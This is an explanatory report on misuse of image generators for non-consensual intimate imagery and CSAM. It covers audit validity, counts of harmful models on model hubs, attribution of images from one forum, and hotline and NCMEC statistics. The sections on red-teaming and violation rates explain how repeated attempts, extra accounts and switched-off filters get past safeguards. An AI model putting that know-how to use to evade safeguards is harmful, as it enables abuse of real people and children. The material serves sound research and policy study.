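# Misuse of open-weight and hosted image generators, and how far audit results carry over

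## How image generators are released, and what an audit can claim

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, an existing photograph, or both. In 2022 these programs became good enough for their pictures to pass as photographs, and people now use them for illustration, advertising and play. Some people also use them to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, or false pictures of candidates and elections. How easily they can do this depends partly on the model and partly on who runs it.

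Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then run or alter the model. The weights are numbers, set in training, that determine what images it produces. A hosted service keeps the weights on the provider's machines, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are trained on many pictures blended with random noise. The network learns which way to move each blend to get back towards the picture. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the learned correction step by step, guided at each step by the text prompt. Training and generation both use a compressed form of the image, much smaller than the full grid of pixels, and a decoder expands the final result.

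*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematics for a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. The blend of picture and noise is z = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is the compressed picture, ε is noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from picture to noise, and generates a picture by following that direction backwards. Without extra training, this takes 50 to 250 passes through the network. Extra training reduces the number of passes, so a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture takes three to five seconds.

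The same network can generate and edit images. With only a text prompt, it invents the whole scene. With a photograph and an instruction, the program also compresses the photograph and places it beside the noise, so the network can keep whatever the instruction doesn't ask it to change. For example, it can change the colour of a car and leave the street as it was. Batifol and colleagues consider it a strength that a person's face remains recognisable through several edits. This is useful to most users, but it would also help someone abuse a stranger's holiday photograph.

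Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of a child. Consent is irrelevant to this definition, and in many jurisdictions the term includes wholly synthetic images. Nudification means using an image tool to remove or alter a person's clothing in an otherwise ordinary picture. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that face swaps, restyling and filling in part of a photograph all begin with an existing picture of a real person, whereas a picture made from text alone may not show anyone real. An editing tool therefore starts with an identifiable victim, while a text-only generator can depict a particular person only if it has learned that person's face.

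An image generator can learn a face through a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces without replacing its weights. Illustrators use adapters to keep a drawing style consistent, while others use them to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Mai and colleagues note that a few images and consumer hardware are enough to train one. People share adapters and altered models on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

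### Who holds the controls

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output. Developers build some safeguards into the weights. For example, Black Forest Labs reports training FLUX.1 Kontext against NCII and CSAM. Other safeguards are filters outside the model that check the request or the generated image, and they work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to release a model. At one end are models that no outsider can access, and at the other are models whose weights, data and code are freely available. Midjourney, which people can use only through its own interface, falls in between. Four positions on this range matter most for the misuse of images.

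| How people reach the model | Who can add filters | Who sees requests | Who can ban a user | Who can fix a fault | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the user's own machine | The user | The user | Nobody | The developer can publish a new version; each user decides whether to install it | Nobody; a hub can delist the file, but copies remain |
| Open weights that a third party runs | The third party | The third party | The third party | The third party, on its own servers | The third party can end its service; the weights stay in circulation |
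| The developer's API | The developer, and any business that builds on the API | The developer and that business | The developer can cut off an account; the business can ban its own customers | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer |
| The developer's consumer app | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer; an app store can also remove the app |

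*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that after release a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that somebody has downloaded. The loss is permanent because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself, so they are not criticizing a rival's practice. Hubs can still delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a real obstacle for casual abusers but a weak one for anybody determined enough to look for a copy elsewhere.

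Two releases from 2022 show the contrast between hosting a model and publishing its weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers in April, required registration, filtered prompts and images, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that anyone running the model could switch off. Researchers later got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion did become working tools for making such imagery, though hosting does not explain the whole difference.

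OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of its training data, while Stability AI had trained on a web collection that contained many of them. The two companies' models therefore differed before either company chose how to release its model.

A company that hosts an image generator can control how people use it, but it doesn't have to. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that people have used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In December 2025, users of xAI's Grok made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on the social network X. Undressing apps are a clearer example. They are also hosted services, perhaps running altered open-weight models, and their operators could filter requests and ban users, but they make money by not doing so.

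### What a violation rate measures

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated question, carried out by the developer, a contractor or an outsider. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce prohibited outputs. Sometimes testers want only a single success, which proves that the system can produce such an output. When they measure how often this happens, they report a violation rate, which is the share of test requests that yield a prohibited output under a stated rule for judging.

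Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured failure rate as an estimate that holds for a particular set of requests, judge and conditions. The judge's errors alone can make a comparison misleading. In one of their examples, two systems each fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The average measured rate is nevertheless 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other, because the judge misses more failures than it wrongly reports on the first and does the reverse on the second.

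Even a perfect judge would leave out how often anyone tries. Misuse exposure is the amount of harmful output to expect from a system in use:

**misuse exposure = number of attempts × share of attempts that succeed**

A system with a lower violation rate can still produce more harmful pictures if it receives more abusive requests. For example, if a hosted service fulfills 1 percent of ten million abusive requests a year and a local model fulfills 60 percent of 100,000, the service would produce 100,000 harmful pictures and the local model 60,000.

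An audit usually estimates only the second factor, and only for the auditor's own requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another model to write 25 rewordings of harmful requests to text models, and found that rewording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Image generators may be less sensitive to wording, but an auditor has little reason to assume that their own phrasing is typical.

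A hosted provider can count the requests it recognises as abusive, but outsiders mostly cannot. Nobody can count the attempts made with open weights. Mai and colleagues describe the evidence that remains, which includes download counts, declared links between models, and the sample pictures that uploaders post. Much of this is self-reported and easy to falsify, and download counts do not show how many pictures were made afterwards. The success rate of attempts is easier to study with open weights, since outsiders can examine the file and, as Tse and colleagues observe, attack it with the same public tools that an abuser would have.

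People who fail once often try again. If a safeguard stops 98 percent of tries and the tries are independent, a person who tries 50 times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once. At the speeds Batifol and colleagues report, generating 50 pictures takes less than five minutes.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Two published rates may therefore look far apart but describe the same safeguard, because they allow different numbers of attempts. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rate for a single attempt would be just under 7 percent.

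Real results can fall short of this formula. Earlier researchers had reported that 31 percent of a set of test requests succeeded on the first try with Llama 2 7B Chat, a text model from Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. With p = 0.31, the formula predicts almost 100 percent. The settings and judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but the shortfall is consistent with some requests succeeding easily and others hardly ever. If the 2 percent in the worked example is an average over a similar mix of requests, plain repetition can succeed for at most 64 percent of them on average, though someone who learns from each refusal may do better.

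Account bans lower K, the number of tries. If a service closes an account after five blocked tries, the chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.98^5, just under 10 percent. Ten accounts restore the 50 tries, so the effect of a ban depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring that difficulty separately for hosted text assistants. The red team keeps its accounts during the main test but takes a time penalty for each ban it would have received, and a second team assesses how hard it is to evade the identity checks. A local copy has no account to close and nobody counting refusals, so the user can keep trying for as long as they like.

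### Where a result may fail to carry over

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for systems, users, times or settings other than those tested. The term comes from social science, and *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to the evaluation of generative AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as information about one configuration. For image generators, that configuration differs from the systems people use in four ways.

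**Between versions of a model.** One product name can cover many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. Batifol and colleagues trained the "dev" variant of FLUX.1 Kontext only on editing, but trained "pro" to generate images from text as well. A violation rate measured on "pro" therefore does not establish the rate for "dev", let alone for a copy to which someone has added a LoRA adapter.

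**Between access surfaces.** An access surface is a way for a user to reach a model, such as an API, a chat interface, a social media feature, a third-party app or a local copy. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that an interface can hide filters that distort a user's impression of the underlying model. An auditor who tests only the API may miss a filter in the app, or assume the app has a filter that only the API has.

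*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluations of hundreds or thousands of requests with the billions that deployed text models process daily, and adds that the real requests may also differ in kind. Clymer and colleagues propose recruiting testers who are more capable than the expected abusers, which gives a cautious bound but doesn't estimate what ordinary users obtain. Where testers can't legally make the real material, they use a proxy test with lawful material instead, and must then argue that the model treats both kinds of material similarly.

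Providers change hosted models without notice, so *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, limits its findings to the period of testing. A downloaded model file stays the same, and a tester can return to it years later, but what people can do with it changes. Kamachee and colleagues describe how, in the months after Stable Diffusion's release, other developers built the tools that made it easy to reproduce a chosen person's likeness. A tester in August 2022 would have examined something less dangerous than what people were using by the end of that year.

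## Modified models on public hubs: a count across eight sites

Since 2022, people have published many modified versions of Stable Diffusion and later open-weight models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 231,252 models on Civitai in January 2025, all but 9,948 of them adapters. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) looked for models whose makers advertise them for uses that hubs forbid or restrict. It found 23,947 on eight hubs, dating from October 2022 to May 2026.

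### From the hubs' rules to a number

Laws on sexual and violent images differ between countries, so Wang and colleagues based their definition of harm on the hubs' own content rules. Seven of the eight hubs publish such rules; the eighth, an archive that gathers models from other sites, does not. Two experts sorted everything that any of the seven prohibits or restricts into ten categories, with 17 subcategories.

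The researchers drew 99 keywords from the rules, about ten per category, and entered them into the hubs' search engines. They kept only checkpoints and LoRA adapters, which left 42,906 candidates. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can read both text and images, to classify whether each candidate generated images from text, based on its title, tags, description and samples. Removing those that did not left 28,948.

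Finally, GPT-5 labeled each of these models with every subcategory that applied. Wang and colleagues counted a model if GPT-5 gave at least one harmful label the highest possible confidence score. About 83 percent of the image models qualified, but the researchers had searched for harmful models, so this figure is not the share of all models on the hubs that are harmful.

To measure GPT-5's errors, two experts labelled 500 random items by hand for each of its two tasks. In the first sample, every item GPT-5 classified as an image generator was one, but it missed about 10 percent of the true ones. In the second, 88 percent of the harm labels it assigned were correct, and it found 94 percent of the harms the experts found. Some of the wrong labels came from warnings. For example, GPT-5 labelled one model as political misinformation because its uploader had asked people not to use it for political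 manipulation. GPT-5 also missed some real people whose names uploaders had disguised. Both samples came from the keyword search results, so these error rates don't cover models the search missed.

### What is in the count

The table gives the larger subcategories, together with political misinformation.

| Advertised use | Entries | Hubs with a rule against it (of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 3 |
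| Explicit anatomy or fetishes | 9,623 | 4 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 3 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4 |
| Likeness of a real person | 935 | 7 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | 731 | 4 |
| Political misinformation | 20 | 5 |

Overall, 75.74 percent of the entries have a sexual label, 37.85 percent an intellectual property label and 3.91 percent a label for violence, gore or horror. The shares overlap because 14,921 entries have more than one label.

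Only three hubs prohibit sexualised poses, the largest subcategory, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face is among them. A model can therefore be counted even if it follows all the rules of the site that hosts it. Much of the sexual material is probably lawful adult content in many countries. The copyright entries have even less to do with image abuse. Two of the earliest, from October 2022, draw characters in the style of Naruto and Pokémon.

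The entries most directly related to abuse are a small part of the total. Those advertised for depicting minors in sexual contexts may produce CSAM. The 935 entries for real people's likenesses make up 3.9 percent of the total, and they may not all be sexual. The 20 entries for political misinformation are little guide to election images, because someone who wants a false picture of a candidate can try a general-purpose model, and Wang and colleagues excluded those. They also excluded models that only edit existing pictures, so the count omits some of the tools best suited to nudification.

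Wang and colleagues count each version of a model separately, and each copy on another hub. The hubs list 9,760 of the 23,947 entries (40.76 percent) as copied from elsewhere, including all 8,318 in the archive. Without these declared copies, 14,187 entries would remain, and some models would still appear in several versions. They call their total a lower bound because their search misses models whose uploaders don't advertise a harmful use. That is reasonable for the number of files in circulation, but they found well under 23,947 distinct models.

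### Why an earlier count found far more real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 models that reproduce real people, nearly all on Civitai. The later study found 935, but the two teams counted different things, so the difference can't be read as a 97 percent fall.

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all 34,439 Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. The count includes models regardless of what their makers intended, and only 14.5 percent also had the tag "sexy". That tag probably understates sexual intent, because Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to use it. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure what the models produce.

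They also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the model family from Black Forest Labs, on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely downloaded ones. They labelled the variants by hand, using names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 reproduced an identifiable person, including 29 percent of the Flux variants and 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants. Of the people reproduced, 96 percent were women. The people depicted on Civitai were not always famous. One model tagged "Celebrity" depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

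Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar total by a different method, counting the adapters that Civitai itself flags as depicting real people. In January 2025 there were 33,804 of these, 15.27 percent of all adapters on the site. Many depict the same people, and after merging duplicates and dropping uncertain cases, Wagner and Cetinic listed 8,243 individuals. The agreement between the two studies makes the scale on Civitai hard to doubt, but it adds no evidence about other hubs.

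Wang and colleagues finished collecting in May 2026, a year after Civitai had banned models of real people, so most of the earlier ones were no longer there. They also searched with words taken from the hubs' rules, which would miss a file labelled only with a woman's name, and GPT-5 sometimes failed to recognise names that were in its input. The count of 935 therefore covers only what a keyword search could still find after the ban, while the count of 34,439 covers nearly everything of one kind that one site offered before it.

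### What downloads measure

A download shows that somebody wanted a model, but not what they did with it. Tracing abusive images in circulation to the models that made them is a separate task.

The download figures are also hard to compare. The "Celebrity" models had 14.9 million downloads in total, about 430 each. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8,801 per entry, and more than 19 million for the most popular, a model for sexual content. Their averages by hub are 23,023 for the archive, 1,549 for Civitai and 699 for Hugging Face, which would give the archive about nine tenths of all downloads. But the archive mainly links to files on other sites, and its figures probably come from those sites, in which case a grand total would count some downloads twice. Hawkins and colleagues could obtain only monthly downloads for Hugging Face, compared with lifetime downloads for Civitai.

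Some people use the models without downloading them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of their entries available through the APIs of two companies, which don't publish how often customers use them. Other people use tools that run in the browser, such as those on Hugging Face that Stan (2026) describes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

Paid requests are better evidence of what people want. Civitai let users offer rewards for custom models or images, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62 percent were for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer could reuse, and 30 percent were for finished images. The subject was a real person in 323 requests, and a woman in 289 of those. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for adult material. The researchers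 still could not see how buyers used what they bought.

### What the hubs did, and where the models went

Before 2025, Civitai's rule against suggestive depictions of real people covered pictures on the site but, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, didn't clearly cover models that could make such pictures elsewhere. The site banned paid requests involving real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some when they wrote up their study.

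Civitai seems to have enforced its rules on children more firmly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for generating photorealistic minors.

Payment companies forced a larger change at Civitai. In April 2025 the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users earning money from real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find, the news site 404 Media reported. The pressure continued, and Civitai stopped taking card payments on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Late that month it banned all models of real people, also citing new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Another of the eight hubs restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, again because of payment companies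 (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

Wang and colleagues interpret their data as showing a migration, and suggest that Civitai's new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. Of the entries dated April 2025, 62 percent are in the archive, and 79 percent of those arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after it announced the rules. A bulk import by the archive or its volunteers seems at least as likely an explanation, because the archive exists to copy other sites and so many entries arrived in one day. The number of new entries on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Those months were too early to show the effect of the ban on depicting real people.

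The evidence of what followed that ban is more direct. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users organised on Discord, a chat platform, to save them. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. When Transformer sent the company a list of such models, it removed some and left others, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders.

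In 2026, Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still reach through the archive. These models make up 11.99 percent of the archive's 8,318 entries, which is the figure the study reports, and 4.2 percent of the full count. Neither percentage shows what share of banned models remain available, since calculating that would require a list of everything Civitai took down.

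The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed links from 2,099 archive entries to 942 Hugging Face repositories (project folders), which belonged to 424 accounts. About 80 percent of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which probably explains why a keyword search of Hugging Face found only 621 entries. The lack of descriptions also weakens moderation that relies on visitors' reports. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share digital fingerprints of the files they remove. Hugging Face could then recognise exact copies without a description, though altered copies could still get through.

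### What a test of the original model can establish

More than half of the 23,947 entries build on Illustrious or Pony, two model families that are modifications of Stable Diffusion XL. These entries are at least two modifications removed from anything that Stability AI released or could have tested.

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave the same harmful prompts to ten popular checkpoints: five Stable Diffusion releases on Hugging Face and five modified versions from Civitai. An automated classifier rated 55 percent of the images from the safest model, Stable Diffusion 3, as harmless, compared with 18 percent for the least safe, a Civitai model.

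Schneider and Hagendorff also asked for compromising pictures of public figures. They got few believable likenesses and judged the risk to be low. Meanwhile, Civitai users were sharing adapters made to produce such likenesses, and had uploaded 34,439 by the end of that year. The finding may well have been right for the ten checkpoints alone, but it was a poor guide to what someone could do by adding an adapter to one of them.

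An auditor who tests a modified model without knowing what it is for could easily miss its harmful effect, because general prompts may not reveal it. Wang and colleagues ran 170 of the modified models they had counted and 18 original models on 34 harmful prompts, and had another AI model rate the images' harmfulness from 1 to 5. Over all the prompts, the originals averaged 3.07 and the modified models 3.12. The modified models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised specialities, and 3.49 when the testers added the activation words their makers recommend. The originals' average covers a different mix of prompts, so it is uncertain how much higher the modified models score on the matching ones.

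Results for a filter that checks only the prompt are an exception, because they don't depend on the model behind it. Wang and colleagues tested five safety mechanisms on six modified models. The one that checked only the prompt flagged 94 percent of attempts on every model. The filter included with a popular software library for running these models checks the finished image, and it flagged between 12 and 29 percent, depending on the model. All the prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often either filter would block an innocent request. The two API companies could put a prompt filter in front of all 3,930 entries they serve, but anyone who downloads a model can choose whether to use one. Only 45 of the 1,141 full checkpoints in the count came with the library's filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

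## Which generators made the abusive images found on one forum

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) tried to work out which models had made the pictures found on one board of 4chan, a site where most people post anonymously. Users there post a photograph of someone and ask for a sexual version, and other users with the software and skill make it for them.

From 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. They identified 24,105 of the files as AI-made sexual images or videos of real people who had not consented. About a third of these were videos.

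### How the researchers sorted the files

With so many files, Cui and colleagues relied mostly on automatic classifiers.

| Task | Method | Evidence that it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count abusive videos | Accept every video | Over 98 percent of 200 random videos were AI-generated sexual content | 8,203 videos |
| Find sexual images | A public classifier trained on about 80,000 images | Earlier studies had used it | Ordinary photographs and memes drop out |
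| Find AI-generated images among the sexual ones | A commercial detector from the company Hive | It did best in an earlier comparison of detectors | 13,539 images |
| Find edited photographs among those Hive called real | A classifier trained on 164 images from the board | No errors on 42 other images | 2,363 images |
| Separate celebrities from other people | Google's Gemini model, run twice, with the second run checking the first | 88 percent correct on 100 hand-labelled images | 55.8 percent of items show people who are not celebrities |

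The search for edited photographs makes up for a weakness in the Hive detector, which checks for fully synthetic pictures. If someone alters only the clothing in a photograph, the face and background are still authentic, and the detector may classify the whole picture as real.

Some of these steps are much better tested than others. If 2 percent of the videos don't belong, the count is too high by only about 160. The classifier for edited photographs is less certain, because it was tested on only 42 images. If half of them were genuine photographs, a classifier that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in ten would still pass without an error about one time in nine. The comparison that favoured Hive tested telling human art from AI images, which is a different task from spotting synthetic sexual photographs.

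None of the steps checks whether the person in a picture is real or consented to it. The count assumes that the person is real and did not consent, which is usually true on a board where people upload photographs of others to have them undressed. But a sexual picture of an invented woman would pass every step and count as a picture of a non-celebrity. The total is therefore a better estimate of AI-made sexual material on the board than of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

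### Who the pictures show

People who are not celebrities appear in 53.5 percent of the images and 60.3 percent of the videos, or 55.8 percent overall. Earlier research found 4.7 percent, and Cui and colleagues conclude from the difference that the abuse has shifted from public figures towards people the users know.

The contrast partly reflects where researchers looked. Earlier studies covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, and model hubs, where uploaders decide what to offer. The 4chan board has no celebrity-only rule, and the person making the request chooses the target. The board might have looked much the same two years earlier, and only repeated counts of it could show a trend.

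The 55.8 percent share for non-celebrities may also be too high, since the classifier counts anyone Gemini doesn't recognise as a non-celebrity. The researchers told Gemini to name a celebrity only when it was very confident, because a first version had mistaken ordinary people for famous ones. If the classifier's 12 percent error rate came entirely from missed celebrities, the true share would be about 44 percent.

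The requests are stronger evidence. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests using a language model that classified 95 percent of a 200-post sample correctly. Of these, 74.8 percent asked for pictures of people who are not celebrities, and an error rate of 12 percent would still leave them in the majority. The researchers could match replies by name or face to only 22.6 percent of requests, but they think more were answered because face matching fails on unclear pictures.

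Editing models, and video models that animate a still picture, need only one photograph of a person, which is also a reason to expect more private individuals among the targets. Training an adapter on a person's face takes about 20 good photographs, which are easy to find for an actress and harder for a colleague. Removing celebrity adapters from hubs would do little to protect people whom abusers target with editing or video models.

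### How a detector names the source

Hive's detector also estimates which generator made a picture. Detectors of this kind are neural networks trained on pictures of known origin. A generator tends to leave faint patterns in its pixels, partly because the same decoder produces every picture, and the detector learns to associate those patterns with the generator. For a new picture, it ranks the possible sources and gives each a confidence score. It can identify only generators whose pictures were in its training data.

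Cui and colleagues assigned each fully generated image to the model at the top of the list. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and used the most common result. They left out the 2,363 edited photographs because most pixels in such a picture come from a camera.

The detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family (the paper's abstract gives 42.7 percent, a difference of about 40 images). Flux was second, with 15.3 percent. The detector attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3 percent to Tencent's Hunyuan.

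Assigning each picture to the highest-scoring generator ignores the detector's confidence. A picture that scores 0.40 for Stable Diffusion and 0.38 for Flux adds as much to Stable Diffusion's share as one that scores 0.99. Cui and colleagues report no test of these attributions on pictures of known origin, so the error rate is unknown. Voting over five frames reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the detector regularly confuses two video models.

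Some indirect evidence suggests the guesses are better than chance. Stable Diffusion XL accounts for 36.4 percent of the celebrity images but only 18.2 percent of the others, which fits the large supply of celebrity adapters made for it. Three quarters of the videos last between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and the official examples for one version of Wan produce 81 frames at 16 frames a second, which is 5.06 seconds. Other video models also make short clips, so the lengths only weakly support Wan in particular.

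The base models that people recommend most on the board rank in the same order as those behind the images. Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 working links to modified models, from posts and from guides that the posts linked to. Stable Diffusion XL was the base model for 35.9 percent of the links and Flux for 29.5 percent. They read this as confirmation that people use the shared models to make the images. But Flux's share of the links is almost twice its share of the images, and people may never have used a model that a guide links to.

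### Do open-weight models dominate?

Cui and colleagues conclude that open-weight models without effective safeguards dominate production. The evidence for this is fairly good for videos on this board but thinner for images. Stable Diffusion and Flux together account for 57.7 percent of the images with an attribution, which exclude edited photographs. If neither family produced any of the edited photographs, their share of all the images would fall to 49 percent. Hosted undressing apps produce this kind of photograph, so excluding these photographs could overstate the share made with open-weight models.

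Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not whether someone ran it on their own computer or through a hosted service. A website that runs an altered copy of Stable Diffusion for paying customers would leave much the same traces as a copy on a personal computer. Companies sell access to Wan through an API, and Black Forest Labs offers some versions of Flux only as a hosted service. The board's users also posted links to websites made for undressing people. The 66.5 percent figure for Wan therefore can't be taken as the share of videos people made on their own machines, beyond the reach of any provider.

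General-purpose hosted services appear to have played a small part. Cui and colleagues found only a few cases in which people got abusive images out of these services despite their restrictions. They identified these cases from the threads, so they would have missed any in which the poster didn't mention the tool.

Users of easy tools are also unlikely to post on the board, because someone who gets what they want from an app has no reason to ask there. People go to the board to ask for pictures they can't make themselves, and those who answer have the hardware and know-how to run models locally. Ding and colleagues describe groups on Telegram, a messaging app, whose members use Grok for the same purpose, and a count there would presumably put a hosted service first. Cui and colleagues cite an outside estimate that Grok was used to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, far more than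 the board's 24,105 items in 41 days.

A small number of users also strongly affect the count. Cui and colleagues identified 61 users who posted under a name and supplied at least five items each. These users posted 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and the most active posted 780. If all 780 were videos, one person's choice of software would determine nearly a tenth of the video attributions.

### What a hotline finds

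The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that is legally permitted to view CSAM and works to get it removed, sees a different group of offenders but also finds that they prefer open-weight models. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for making AI-generated CSAM, because they run locally and nobody moderates the prompts. Members of some dark web forums advise against hosted tools such as Grok's image generator because they fear the provider could trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use such tools.

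This is useful evidence about motive, which a detector can't supply. But the IWF gives no breakdown by generator, and people who join a dark web forum are likely to be unusually careful to avoid being identified. Less careful offenders may use hosted tools and never appear on the forum. The IWF has found AI companion sites that offered to generate criminal images alongside sexual chats, and members of the public had reached some of them through advertisements on mainstream social media.

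The IWF's totals are hard to interpret because they combine still images and videos. It assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos as criminal in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 15,036, so the 2024 figure was about 7,000. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, so still images fell by about a third. Still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

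Some of this may reflect a real move to video, as IWF analysts believe, after several open-weight video models came out in 2025. The IWF warns that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. A few large finds can also change these totals. In 2024 the IWF's 7,000 items came from 193 reports, about 36 items per report, while in 2025 there were 491 reports with about 16 items each.

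Reports from victims depend less on where analysts look. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK reported to a removal service 420 cases of sexual imagery of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may not have involved AI. Reports may also have risen because more children know about the service.

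### What companies report

In the United States, companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Of these, 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides them as follows.

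| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
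| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made material are about half a percent of the total. NCMEC's figure of 182,000 reports about offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material also includes the next two groups of users. Childlight, a child safety institute, later put the 2025 total for all AI-related reports at over 400,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). That is close to the number of reports left after excluding Amazon's.

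A company can look bad because it searches thoroughly, as Amazon did in the first half of 2025, when it filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports. The press and some lawmakers took the reports as evidence of huge numbers of AI-generated images, but in January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its training data for matches with known abuse images. It had set the matching so loosely that many of the reports were probably false alarms. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for training data, uploads, prompts and generated images.

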